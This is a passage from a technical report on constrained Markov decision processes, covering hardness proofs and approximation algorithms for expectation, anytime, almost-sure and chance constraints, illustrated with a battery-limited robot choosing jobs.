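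Two anytime constraints have the same effect. Suppose the robot has two batteries of 15 units each and must do five jobs, which use 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 units. It chooses which battery to use for each job. The jobs need all 30 units, so the robot must split the jobs into two sets that use exactly 15 each, such as 7 + 8 and 4 + 5 + 6. If it instead assigns the largest jobs first, always to the fuller battery, it ends up with 2 units in each battery and the 4-unit job still to do.

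Deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits evenly like this is the Partition problem, which is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu use it to prove their second theorem, that finding a feasible policy is NP-hard when there are two or more anytime constraints. Approximating the best value while staying within the budgets is NP-hard for the same reason. Suppose the robot earns 1 for finishing the shift. An algorithm that always stayed within both budgets and earned at least a fixed percentage of the best value, even 1 per cent, would have to find a feasible policy whenever one exists, and so it would solve Partition.

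The problem remains hard if the jobs are optional. Suppose the robot may abandon the shift at any point without penalty, but then loses the reward. A feasible policy is then trivial to find, but earning any reward still requires an even split, so guaranteeing 1 per cent of the best value is still NP-hard.

The paper's abstract describes approximation as NP-hard "in general", but the theorem applies only when there are at least two constraints. With one anytime constraint, McMahan's FPTAS applies. For deterministic policies, approximation is also NP-hard under two expectation constraints or two almost-sure constraints. This hardness does not extend to randomised policies under two expectation constraints. For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin for each job uses 15 units from each battery on average. This offers little safety, however, because 15 runs in 16 require more from one of the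 batteries than it holds.

### A best value that jumps

Under a strict budget, a small cut in the budget can also cause a large drop in the best achievable value, as the three-job problem shows. With 5 units of charge, the best value is 22. With 4.99 units, the robot can no longer do the second and third jobs together, and the best value falls to 18, from the first and third. Just below 4 units it falls to 16, and just below 3 it falls to 10. Under a limit on expected cost, with randomisation, the same cut from 5 to 4.99 lowers the best value only from 24 to 23.96.

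McMahan and Zhu prove that under anytime constraints the best value changes continuously with the rewards but not with the costs or the budget. For example, if a robot's only worthwhile job uses its whole battery, even a slightly smaller battery makes the job impossible, and there is no limit on how much value the robot can lose. They conclude that continuous methods such as linear programming do not work for these problems.

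The jump makes even small errors in the model serious. If the third job uses 3.01 units instead of 3, the plan worth 22 is no longer feasible. A designer who knows each job's resource use to within 1 per cent still has no general bound on how much value a cautious plan gives up. The jump does not explain why the problem is hard, however, since the one-job example has it too and is easy to solve.

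Letting the policy exceed the budget slightly makes many anytime-constrained problems tractable, but McMahan and Zhu prove that this can fail when costs may be negative, as they are when the robot recharges. Suppose the budget is 1 unit, while single jobs use millions of units and single recharges supply millions. If all the amounts are whole numbers, letting the robot overspend by 1 per cent of the budget, or 0.01 units, makes no new plan feasible, so the relaxed problem is the same as the exact one. If costs were never negative, the robot could ignore any job larger than its budget. When they can be negative, a fast method needs some bound on the largest cost relative to the budget.

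### Stationary policies that must be safe after every history

Gan and Mandal prove a hardness result for stationary policies, including randomised ones, under the subprocess constraint. The result holds even when small errors are allowed in both the reward and the constraint.

Their starting point is a problem called 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₄", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause. Gan and Mandal use a version with a gap, in which either every clause can be true at once or no assignment satisfies more than a fraction β of them. Håstad proved in 2001 that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard for any β between 7/8 and 1. (Guessing at random satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, if each clause has three different variables.)

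The MDP begins by drawing a clause at random. The policy then either gives up and earns nothing or picks one of the clause's three entries. Picking an entry leads to a state for that entry's variable, where the policy chooses between "true", which has no reward or cost, and "false", which has a reward and a cost of 1. If the entry was a plain variable such as x₁, the policy has already collected a reward and a cost of γ on the way. The limit on expected cost from that point on is also γ, so the policy has to choose "true". If the entry was a negation such as "not x₄", the policy has collected nothing so far and has to choose "false" to earn anything.

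A stationary policy must act the same way in a variable's state whichever clause led there, so it cannot treat x₁ as true for one clause and false for another. Its choices therefore amount to a truth assignment, and its reward depends on how many clauses that assignment satisfies. With γ = 0.9, a satisfiable formula allows a value of 0.729. If the formula is far from satisfiable and β = 0.9, the best value is at most 0.693, even if the policy may exceed each limit by up to 0.045. An algorithm that always came within 0.018 of the best stationary policy's value could distinguish the two kinds of formula, so finding a policy that close to the best is NP-hard.

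The theorem only covers errors below certain small constants. For example, a fast method that achieved half of the best value would not contradict it.

In this MDP, a policy with memory can earn 0.729 on every formula, satisfiable or not, by choosing "true" after a plain variable and "false" after a negation. Gan and Mandal prove that finding history-dependent policies is tractable in general if small errors are acceptable. Allowing a larger class of policies makes the problem easier here, as randomisation does under expected costs, so restricting a robot to simple policies may make the computation harder.

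The table sets out which task is NP-hard under each constraint.

| Constraint | Policies | What is NP-hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expectation limit | Deterministic | The exact optimum | *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* |
| One chance limit | Deterministic | Any feasible policy | Xu and Mannor; McMahan |
| One anytime limit | All | The exact optimum | McMahan and Zhu |
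| Two anytime limits | All | Any feasible policy, and so any approximation that respects the budgets | McMahan and Zhu |
| Two expectation or almost-sure limits | Deterministic | Any feasible policy | McMahan |
| Subprocess limits | Stationary | A policy within small constant errors of the best | Gan and Mandal |

### Why a hard problem may have easy instances

Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can perform any of the tasks in the table on every instance, but a designer's particular problem may still be easy.

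Knapsack and Partition are hard only when the costs are large or very precise, so the proofs based on them depend on such costs. A robot that counts a 10-unit battery in whole units can add the charge level to its table. Xu and Mannor likewise give a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for their chance-constrained problem. Coarser units would not help with the 3-SAT proof, because its only rewards and costs are 0, γ and 1.

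McMahan and Zhu suggest that worst-case analysis may be too pessimistic for anytime constraints. Because the best value is so sensitive to exact costs, they propose studying average instances, or instances with small random changes to the costs. The reductions do not show whether such instances are easier to solve.

Some large problems appear manageable in practice. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, report finding a policy for a chance-constrained problem with more than 10¹³ states in 3 minutes. They replace the chance constraint with a condition on each history separately, which guarantees that the original constraint holds. This result is consistent with the hardness proofs, because the new condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it may exclude the best policy, and one large problem is little evidence about the worst case.

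### Hidden states and compact models

All the problems so far assume that the robot knows which state it is in. If it only has partial observations, such as a noisy position sensor, planning can be hard even without a cost constraint. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) proves that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a stationary policy within a constant factor of the best one. For history-dependent policies over a fixed number of steps, it proves the same unless P equals PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. That is an even safer assumption, because P = PSPACE would imply P = NP. The paper also notes that existing algorithms are fast and accurate on many instances, and that the proofs only exclude a guarantee for all of them.

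They also show that planning is hard for robots that observe the full state. An MDP with many variables is usually written compactly, as rules for how each variable changes, instead of as a table of states. Finding a policy within a fixed amount of the best is EXP-hard in the length of that compact description, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either, whether or not P equals NP.

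## Approximation proofs for one constraint: putting a budget or a value target into the state

The Bellman recursion fails on constrained problems because the current state omits information the robot needs. Approximation algorithms for a single constraint add this information to the state as one number, then round it to keep the table small. Rounding makes the policy meet its budget only approximately if the number tracks cost, but affects the reward instead if the number tracks reward, which is usually better when the budget is a safety limit.

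### Counting the charge already used

Under an anytime constraint, a policy that does not remember its past costs can do very badly. McMahan and Zhu prove this with a two-step example. Suppose the robot's first trip uses either 10 units of charge or none, with equal probability, and the second step offers a job that pays 100 and uses 10 units. With a 10-unit battery, a robot that remembers the first trip takes the job on half of its runs and earns 50 on average. A robot without that memory can never take the job, because it would need 20 units on half of its runs, so it earns nothing however much the job pays.

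But the robot only needs to remember the total of its past costs, because two histories that reach the same place at the same step with the same total leave it with the same options. So McMahan and Zhu replace each state s with pairs (s, k), where k is the cost so far, and remove any action that could take the total over the budget. For example, if a job usually uses 2 units but sometimes uses 4, the robot may take it only when at least 4 units are left. The result is an unconstrained MDP, which any standard method can solve.

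The algorithm first works forwards to find which pairs can occur. In the three-job problem, the jobs pay 6, 10 and 12 and use 1, 2 and 3 units, and the battery holds 5. The total used is 0 before the first job, 0 or 1 after the first decision, 0, 1, 2 or 3 after the second, and any whole number from 0 to 5 after the third. It never reaches 6, because a robot that has used 3 units may not take the third job. So there are at most six possible totals at any step.

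A second pass then works backwards and fills in the best reward still obtainable from each pair.

| Charge used so far | Before job 1 | Before job 2 | Before job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 (skip) | 22 (take) | 12 (take) |
| 1 | – | 12 (skip) | 12 (take) |
| 2 | – | – | 12 (take) |
| 3 | – | – | 0 (skip) |

For example, a robot that has used 1 unit before job 2 can earn 10 from that job and then nothing, or skip it and earn 12 from job 3. At the start, the robot can earn at most 6 + 12 = 18 if it takes job 1, and 22 if it skips it. This table has seven entries for a problem with only eight plans, so it saves almost nothing. With 30 such jobs and the same battery, it would have at most 180 entries, compared with about a billion plans.

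The forward pass can produce pairs that leave no permitted action. For example, if the third job were compulsory, a robot that had already used 3 units would have no permitted action left. The backward pass gives such a pair a value of minus infinity, so the best policy avoids it. McMahan and Zhu prove that the remaining values match the best that any policy could achieve, including policies that use the whole record of costs.

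The running time is of order H S² A n D, where H, S and A are the numbers of steps, states and actions, n is the number of different costs one action can have, and D is the largest number of cost totals at any step. For a robot with 20 possible places, 4 actions, 10 steps, fixed costs (n = 1) and a 10-unit battery counted in whole units, D is at most 11, so the computation takes about 176,000 operations, 11 times as many as without the battery limit.

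### Rounding the costs

The method is fast only if D is small. If 30 jobs use 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on, every set of jobs has a different total, so D can reach about a billion if the battery is large enough. McMahan and Zhu show that limiting the precision of the costs limits D, which is at most H × 2^(b+1) if each cost has at most b binary digits. For H = 10 steps, this bound is about 20,000 when b = 10 and 21 million when b = 20.

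Such an algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that its running time is exponential in one chosen quantity, here the precision of the costs, and polynomial in everything else. If the precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size, the running time is polynomial. McMahan and Zhu add that real computers store numbers with fixed precision, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time on any real system. This is true, but with 32 binary digits the bound for ten steps is still about 86 billion totals. They acknowledge that the exact method can require too much computation to be practical. In their test, which used one state and random costs, it took about a minute for 15 jobs, and each further job can double the number of totals.

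The approximate version rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, so over H steps the recorded total is at most ε below the true total. Every plan within budget stays within budget under the rounded costs, so the best plan under rounded costs earns at least as much as the best feasible plan. But its true cost may be as high as B + ε. This is the (0, ε) approximation from the start of the report.

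For example, suppose the third job uses 3.01 units instead of 3, so that the plan worth 22 exceeds the robot's budget by 0.01. With ε = 0.3 and three steps, the algorithm rounds each job's usage down to a multiple of 0.1, so it counts the third job as 3 units and still returns that plan.

Charging stations widen the range of possible totals because they can push the total far below zero. Below some point, extra charge makes no difference, since even taking the highest-cost action at every remaining step could not drain the battery. The algorithm treats all totals below that point as equal. If c_max is the largest cost of any action, the totals it still has to distinguish span at most H × c_max, so the grid has about H² c_max/ε points. With ten steps and ε = 0.5, that is about 1,000 points if c_max is 5 and 200 million if c_max is a million.

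The running time is of order H⁵ S² A c_max²/ε², which is polynomial only if c_max is at most polynomial in the problem size. If the permitted overspend is a percentage of the budget instead of a fixed amount, it is enough for c_max to be at most a polynomial multiple of B. McMahan and Zhu's hardness proof for negative costs implies that some such condition is necessary.

If the robot must not overspend at all, the designer can run the same algorithm with a budget of B − ε, but this may lose a lot of value. The designer can check for this by running both versions. The version that may overspend earns at least the best feasible value, and the strict version earns at most that value, so if their values are close, the strict policy is nearly optimal.

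McMahan and Zhu tried this on random knapsack problems with 10 to 50 jobs and a permitted overspend of 10 per cent. The two values were close even in the worst of ten trials for each number of jobs. This suggests that sudden drops in value may be uncommon when job sizes are random, though that would not apply to a robot with one indispensable job that only just fits the budget. In a speed test, the approximate version handled 100 jobs in about two seconds. However, the budget was 100 and no job used more than 1 unit, so the limit never restricted the choice of jobs and the test measured only how quickly the program could fill its table.

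### Sauté RL: the same idea with a neural network

A table of charge levels is practical only when the rest of the state is small. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the idea to problems with continuous states, where a neural network replaces the table. They add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at B, and after a step with cost c it becomes

z′ = (z − c)/γ.

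Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. If γ = 0.9 and a robot with a budget of 10 uses one unit per step, its remaining budget after each step is (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10, so it stays at 10. This is correct, because one unit per step has a total discounted cost of exactly 10. In the experiments, Sootla and colleagues set this discount factor to 1, so z was the remaining budget. Their costs are never negative, so a run that ends within budget was within budget throughout, and the almost-sure and anytime constraints coincide.

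McMahan and Zhu remove actions that might break the limit, which requires knowing the costs each action can incur. Sauté RL instead changes the objective. Once z falls below zero, a fixed penalty n replaces the normal task cost at every step. The change is a wrapper around the simulator, so it works with almost any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy that has a finite expected cost is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint. Sootla and colleagues prove that the Bellman recursion holds on the enlarged state for any finite penalty n, and that the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. But with a finite penalty, the optimal policy may still risk violating the constraint. Suppose a short cut on the last step lowers the cost by 1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exhausting the battery. If the penalty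 is 200, the expected penalty is only 0.2, so the optimal policy takes the short cut. A penalty above 1,000 would make the short cut suboptimal, but a rarer failure would need a larger penalty.

The theory calls for a penalty that grows without limit, but training works best with a moderate one. On a double-pendulum balancing task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget. Raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 produced extra outliers, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

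The results are nevertheless better than those of methods that limit only average cost. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, three standard algorithms trained with the wrapper kept every test run within budget. Versions that used a Lagrange multiplier and constrained policy optimisation, an established method for expectation constraints, both exceeded the budget on some runs. On the double pendulum, these methods met the limit on average, with policies that were cautious from some starting positions and risky from others.

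Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe with probability one, which no finite test can establish. They trained with five random seeds and tested each policy on 100 runs, and 500 runs without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent. In Safety Gym, a harder set of simulated navigation tasks with 46 or 56 state variables, a few runs exceeded the budget, and a few others were so cautious that they lowered the average performance.

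Putting the remaining budget in the state mattered a lot on the double pendulum. Without it, the policy left much of the budget unused and performed worse, similar to the two-step example. It mattered little on the swing-up task, because all runs started from similar positions and had similar budgets left at each moment.

The extra variable also lets one policy work for many budgets, since a new budget only changes the starting value of z. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from some violations. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved compliance. However, the wrapper does not prevent violations during training, and each further constraint would add another variable to the state.

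### Tracking the reward still owed

When the limit is on expected cost, the right action can depend on branches that the robot did not take, so tracking past costs does not solve the problem. McMahan's 2024 algorithm for deterministic policies tracks reward instead of cost. It handles these problems too, and it never exceeds the budget.

The algorithm first swaps the objective and the constraint, so it minimises the robot's cost of earning a required reward instead of maximising the reward within a budget. The answers for the three jobs are as follows.

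| Required reward | Least charge | Jobs to take |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 6 | 1 | First |
| Above 6, up to 10 | 2 | Second |
| Above 10, up to 16 | 3 | First and second |
| Above 16, up to 18 | 4 | First and third |
| Above 18, up to 22 | 5 | Second and third |
| Above 22, up to 28 | 6 | All three |

With 5 units of charge, the highest reward the robot can earn is 22. The algorithm does not need this number as an input, because it computes the least charge required for each reward target and then picks the highest target within the budget.

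The state now includes the reward that the robot still has to earn. If the robot starts at 22 and skips the first job, this amount stays at 22. It falls to 12 after the second job and to 0 after the third. If a run ends with the amount above 0, the algorithm gives the run an infinite cost, so a policy that minimises cost earns the required reward whenever it can.

When an action can lead to several states, the robot must decide how much it will owe in each of them. If it owes v now and will owe v(s′) in state s′, the demands must satisfy

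r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v.

Suppose the robot has a demand of 10, takes an action that yields 2, and then goes north or south with equal probability. The demands for the two next states must average at least 8, so they could be 8 and 8, 16 and 0, or 4 and 12. The robot chooses the combination with the lowest cost. An action in the new problem therefore consists of an ordinary action and a demand for each possible next state.

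These demands solve the problem of parallel branches. In the earlier example with the fast and slow roads, a demand of 10 in the south forces the robot to take the fast road, and a demand of 6 lets it take the slow one. The robot needs no information about the north because the algorithm already took the north into account when it set the demand. A Lagrange multiplier does something similar for randomised policies. But a demand of 22 makes the robot skip the first of the three jobs and take the other two, which no multiplier can do.

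### A knapsack problem inside one Bellman update

Choosing the demands can be NP-hard, even for a single update of one table entry. Suppose the three jobs from the earlier example are placed in three equally likely districts, one in each. In each district, the algorithm can demand either nothing, at zero cost, or the full reward for that job. To secure an average reward of 22/3 at the lowest cost, it has to decide which jobs to demand, which is the original three-job problem. Trying every combination is infeasible for large problems, since 1,000 possible demands for each of 100 next states would give 10³⁰⁰ combinations.

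McMahan's solution is to run a second dynamic programme inside the update. It goes through the possible next states one at a time and records how much expected reward the action and the demands so far have secured. Call this amount u. For an expectation constraint, the least cost of the demands from the i-th next state onwards is

g(i, u) = min over w of [ pᵢ C(i, w) + g(i + 1, u + pᵢ w) ],

where pᵢ is the probability of that next state, w is the demand there, and C(i, w) is the least cost of meeting it, which the algorithm has already computed for the following step. After the last next state, g is 0 if u has reached v and infinite if it has not.

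In the three-district example, u starts at 0. It can take two values after the first district (0 or 2), four after the second (0, 2, 10/3 or 16/3) and eight after the third. The number of values can double with each next state, as the number of cost totals could with each job, so the algorithm rounds u down to a grid point after every next state.

### Why rounding rewards keeps the policy within budget

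McMahan also rounds the demands themselves. The grid spacing is

δ = ε / (H(S + 1) + 1).

In one update, the algorithm may round u as many as S times, and rounding the demands can lose another δ, so the update can lose up to (S + 1)δ of reward, or H(S + 1)δ over H steps. Rounding the initial target can lose one more δ, which brings the maximum total loss to exactly ε.

Each update accepts demands that appear to fall short by up to (S + 1)δ, so rounding never excludes a plan that meets its target. The least cost that the algorithm finds for the rounded target is therefore never higher than the true least cost. The algorithm does not round costs, so the cost it computes for its policy is the true one. If that cost is at most B, the policy is feasible and loses at most ε of reward.

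The theorem covers any single constraint of a suitable kind. The algorithm either correctly reports that no deterministic policy is feasible, or returns a deterministic policy that stays within the budget and earns within ε of the best such policy. Under an expectation constraint, a randomised policy may earn more.

The policy is deterministic but not stationary, because it depends on the reward still required. A robot that returns to the same place may act differently if the amount still required has changed, but the same history always leads to the same action.

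An earlier approximation scheme for expectation constraints needed strong assumptions, such as a fixed number of steps. McMahan says his result settles three open questions, one each for expectation, almost-sure and anytime constraints. The question about expectation constraints had been open for nearly 25 years, since Feinberg's hardness proof.

### Which constraints qualify

McMahan calls a cost measure time-space recursive if it meets two requirements. The cost from now on must equal the immediate cost plus some combination of the future costs from the possible next states, and the algorithm must be able to build up that combination one next state at a time, as the inner dynamic programme does. The combination must also never fall when the future cost of one next state rises. Otherwise, minimising the cost in each next state might not minimise the total.

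In the table, c is the immediate cost, C(s′) is the cost from state s′ onward, and each maximum is over the possible next states.

| Constraint | Cost from now on |
|---|---|
| Expectation | c + Σ p(s′) C(s′) |
| Almost-sure | c + max C(s′) |
| Anytime | c + max(0, max C(s′)) |

The zero in the last row prevents later charging from offsetting an earlier shortfall. For the earlier route that uses 12 units and then takes on 5, the almost-sure formula gives 12 − 5 = 7, while the anytime formula gives 12 + max(0, −5) = 12, over the budget of 10.

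Chance constraints do not have this form. A robot cannot compute its probability of failure today by adding today's cost to some combination of tomorrow's probabilities, because each probability depends on how much charge is left. Adding the charge to the state would not restore the guarantee in general, since finding any feasible policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard. McMahan leaves open whether some condition weaker than time-space recursion would be enough for an efficient algorithm.

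The method extends to random costs if each action has at most m possible costs. The robot then sets a separate demand for each combination of cost and next state, which increases the running time by a factor of m³. The method also handles discounted problems that run forever, by cutting off the run once the remaining reward is negligible. After the cut-off, the robot must always have a zero-cost action available so that it does not exceed the budget later.

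### Polynomial, but how fast?

The running time is of order

H⁷ S⁵ A r_max³ / ε³,

where r_max is the size of the largest reward. This is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε as long as r_max is too, so the algorithm is an FPTAS. But the exponents are large. Consider a modest problem with 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.1. The grid spacing is 0.1/1,011, or about 0.0001, and values can lie anywhere from −10 to 10, so each state needs about 200,000 grid values. The formula gives

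10⁷ × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10³ = 5 × 10²⁰ operations

before constants. At a billion operations a second, this would take about 16,000 years. The constants make it worse, since multiplying out the actual numbers of grid points gives about 8 × 10²¹. Doubling the number of states multiplies the time by 32, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 128.

McMahan also describes a faster version. The original algorithm adds up the secured reward and compares it with the debt v at the end, so it needs a separate inner table for each v. The faster version starts from v, subtracts the secured reward, and compares what is left with the immediate reward. This final comparison is the same for every v, so one inner table works for all of them. The running time falls to order H⁵ S⁴ A r_max²/ε², which for the same problem is 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about 58 days at a billion operations per second.

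Memory is also a concern. With 10 steps, 100 states and 200,000 grid values, the policy has 200 million entries. Each entry holds an action and up to 100 demands, so storing the policy can take up to about 20 billion numbers.

These estimates assume that every action can lead to every state, which is rarely true of a robot. If each action has at most three possible next states, the inner dynamic programme has only three stages, and the algorithm can use a coarser grid because it rounds less often. Reworking the faster version's bound for this case gives about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations for the same problem, or a little over two minutes. This figure is inferred from the proof, not from a theorem in the paper, and it ignores constants. McMahan reports no experiments, so it is unclear how the algorithm would perform in practice.

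Large rewards are a problem for the additive guarantee, since multiplying r_max by 1,000 multiplies the original running time by a billion. McMahan therefore gives a second version whose policy earns at least (1 − ε) times the best value. Its grid points grow by a constant factor instead of a constant amount, so their number depends on the logarithm of the rewards. The running time is of order

H⁷ S⁵ A log³(r_max / (r_min p_min)) / ε³,

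where r_min is the smallest reward and p_min is the smallest transition probability. The same speed-up lowers the exponents here too. Taken literally, the formula is infinite if any reward or transition probability is zero, as when the robot skips a job. The natural repair is to use the smallest positive values and give zero its own grid point.

Both versions need their assumptions about rewards. If all rewards are whole numbers, any policy for the three-job problem that is within 0.5 of the best value is optimal. An additive scheme that was fast for rewards of any size would therefore solve the knapsack problem exactly. The relative version needs rewards that are never negative. If the robot received a reward of −22 at the start of its shift, its best value would be 0, and a policy within 10 per cent of 0 would again have to be optimal.

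The algorithm also handles only one constraint of these kinds. With two, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. The method in McMahan's 2025 paper instead tracks artificial budgets and allows small constraint violations.

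## Approximation proofs for several constraints, chance constraints and constraints after every history

McMahan's 2024 algorithm stores the least cost of earning each amount of reward. With two constraints there may be no single least cost, because one plan can have a lower cost under the first constraint and another plan a lower cost under the second. The algorithm does not handle chance constraints. In other methods, the policy tracks a different quantity, such as a limit on future cost, a permitted probability of failure, or a joint target for reward and cost.

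### Dividing a budget among branches

McMahan's 2025 algorithm gives the robot an artificial budget b, which limits its expected cost from the current step onwards. When an action can lead to several states, the robot chooses an artificial budget b(s′) for each of them, and these must satisfy

c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b.

In the earlier example, a coin toss sends the robot north or south, and the robot may use 6 units of charge on average. If the northern job uses 4 units, the robot can set budgets of 4 for the north and 8 for the south, which is enough to take the fast road. Budgets of 6 and 6 also average 6, but they leave 2 units unused in the north and too few in the south for the fast road. The algorithm looks for the split with the highest expected reward.

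These budgets play the same role as the adjusted limits that Chong, Miller and Adaska used to restore Bellman's principle. Calculating an adjusted limit directly requires knowing the best policy on all the other branches. The algorithm avoids this by first solving each state for every budget it might receive, then choosing how to split the budget.

Under an almost-sure constraint, the condition becomes c(s, a) + max b(s′) ≤ b. Each next state can then have the whole remaining budget, so the budget does not need to be divided among them.

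The number of exact budgets can be enormous. McMahan's upper bound for a problem with two states, two actions and ten steps is 2¹⁰²³. Finding the best way to split a budget among the next states is also a knapsack problem. Like the 2024 algorithm, this one goes through the next states one at a time and rounds at each step, but it rounds costs.

Suppose the grid spacing is 0.1, the budget is 6, and the robot considers budgets of 4.1 and 7.9 for the two branches. Half of 4.1 is 2.05, which the algorithm rounds up to 2.1. Adding half of 7.9 gives 6.05, which it rounds up to 6.1. The true average is exactly 6, so a strict test on the rounded total would wrongly reject this split. The algorithm therefore accepts rounded totals up to (S + 1) grid steps above the budget, where S is the number of states. With two states, the limit is 6.3. The algorithm also accepts some splits that are slightly over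 budget, such as 4.1 and 8.3, whose true average is 6.2.

Over H steps, these allowances and the rounding of the initial budget add up to at most H(S + 1) + 1 grid steps. If the grid spacing is ε divided by that number, as in 2024, the total violation is at most ε. The proof requires that an error in the future costs changes the current cost by no more than the size of that error. Averages and maxima both have this property, so the errors add up instead of multiplying.

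### What the (0, ε) guarantee covers

For a finite set of states, the algorithm returns a policy that earns at least as much as the best feasible policy and exceeds each limit by at most ε. The limits may be of different types, so a designer could cap the robot's average energy use, its worst-case battery use and its probability of a late delivery in the same problem. The method also extends to randomised policies if a linear programme replaces each maximisation.

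The algorithm is right whenever it reports that no feasible policy exists, but it can return a policy even when the original limits are impossible to meet. Suppose the robot has the five jobs from the Partition example, which use 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 units, but each of its two batteries now holds 14.5 units. No assignment fits, because the jobs need 30 units and the batteries hold 29 in total. With ε = 0.5, the algorithm can still return the split into 15 and 15.

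With batteries of 15 units and the same ε, the algorithm would find the exact split, because every job uses a whole number of units. This is compatible with the NP-hardness of Partition, because the hard instances have very large job sizes and, with two constraints, the running time grows with the sixth power of the largest cost. The running time is therefore guaranteed to be polynomial only if the costs are at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

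Another version lets the policy exceed each budget by a fraction ε of that budget instead of a fixed amount. McMahan states that this version covers every problem with non-negative costs. This clearly holds for almost-sure constraints, since a feasible policy can never take an action that costs more than the budget. It is less clear for expectation constraints, because the best policy might, once in a billion runs, take an action that costs a million times the budget.

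### Why time grows exponentially with the number of constraints

With m constraints, the state has to include m artificial budgets. If each budget has N possible values, there are Nᵐ combinations. One update loops over the current budgets, the budgets for the next state and the rounded running totals, so its work grows with N³ᵐ. N itself is about H²Sc/ε, where c is the difference between the largest and smallest cost of an action. The stated running time is of order

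H^(6m + 1) S^(4m + 2) A c^(3m) / ε^(3m),

where A is the number of actions. The exponent of S appears to be higher than necessary. The proof bounds the number of running totals by a sum of two terms, one of which is Sᵐ, and then multiplies the terms instead of adding them. Adding them gives S^(3m + 2), which for one constraint matches the exponents of the original 2024 algorithm. This correction is inferred from the proof and is not in the paper.

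The table applies the lower count, without constant factors, to the earlier problem with 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions, costs between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1.

| Constraints | Budget combinations | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁵ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10³⁵ |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

Even with one constraint, this is as slow as the original 2024 algorithm. So the theorem settles which problems have polynomial-time approximations, but the algorithm as analysed is not practical.

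Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. McMahan proves that if the number of constraints may grow with the size of the problem, even as slowly as a fixed root of that size, then finding a policy that is feasible to within ε is NP-hard. The proof starts from the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to visit every stop in a network exactly once. Suppose a robot has n steps to visit n stops, and each stop has its own constraint requiring a visit. Only a Hamiltonian path satisfies them all. Allowing a small violation ε does not make the problem easier, because a deterministic policy in a deterministic network either visits a stop or misses it entirely. The result does not apply to randomised policies under expectation constraints, because linear programming can handle any number of such constraints.

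### Chance constraints: impossible in 2024, possible in 2025

In his 2024 paper, McMahan excludes chance constraints because even finding a feasible policy under them is NP-hard. In 2025 he proves that they can be approximated in polynomial time. He describes this as the first such proof for chance constraints, although he credits Khonji and colleagues with an earlier scheme for problems with a constant number of steps.

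The two results are consistent because they ask for different things. The 2024 standard requires a policy that exceeds the budget B with probability at most δ. The 2025 algorithm guarantees only that

P[total cost > B + ε] ≤ δ + ε.

It relaxes both limits because it rounds two quantities. It first adds the robot's total charge use to the state and rounds it, as McMahan and Zhu do for anytime constraints, so the budget becomes B + ε. It then assigns a cost of 1 to a run that ends over budget and 0 to any other run. The expected value of this cost is the probability of overspending, so the chance constraint becomes an expectation constraint with budget δ. The artificial budget is now a permitted probability of failure, which the robot divides among its branches. Rounding these probabilities changes δ to δ + ε.

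For example, suppose the robot ends up in one of three remote districts with probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 per cent. Each district has one job, and these pay 6, 5 and 4 respectively. Any of them uses far more charge than the budget allows. The robot earns nothing elsewhere and is allowed to exceed its budget on at most 5 per cent of runs. The jobs would add 0.06, 0.10 and 0.12 to its expected reward and 1, 2 and 3 percentage points to its failure rate. This is the three-job knapsack problem again, with probabilities in place of charge. The best deterministic policy takes the second and third jobs, for an expected reward of 0.22. If ε is 1 percentage point, the algorithm may take all three, for an expected reward of 0.28 and a failure rate of 6 per cent.

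Relaxing the budget alone would not make this problem easier, because each job exceeds the budget by a wide margin. The original three-job problem has no randomness, so relaxing the failure rate alone would not help there. A deterministic plan exceeds the budget either always or never, and raising the permitted failure rate from 5 to 6 per cent allows no new plans. An algorithm that guarantees at least the best feasible value therefore has to relax both the budget and the failure rate.

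The relaxed failure rate matters most when δ is small. If the designer allows failure on one run in a thousand (δ = 0.001) and ε is 0.01, the policy may fail on 11 runs in a thousand. Planning with tighter limits can prevent this only if ε is smaller than δ.

The running time rises steeply as ε shrinks. Adding the charge totals increases the number of states to order SH²c/ε. Substituting this into McMahan's formula gives a running time of order H¹⁹S⁶Ac⁶/ε⁹, or 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations for the modest problem. This estimate is far too pessimistic, because each action leads to at most 100 next states and failure probabilities only range from 0 to 1. A direct count that uses both facts gives about 5 × 10²⁰ operations at ε = 0.1, and 10,000 times as many at ε = 0.01.

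### Continuous states and a small test

McMahan extends the method to a state that can be any number in an interval, such as the robot's position along a corridor. The algorithm rounds the position to a grid and then proceeds as before. Rounding changes the rewards as well as the costs, so the guarantee becomes (ε, ε): the policy may lose up to ε of reward and exceed each limit by up to ε.

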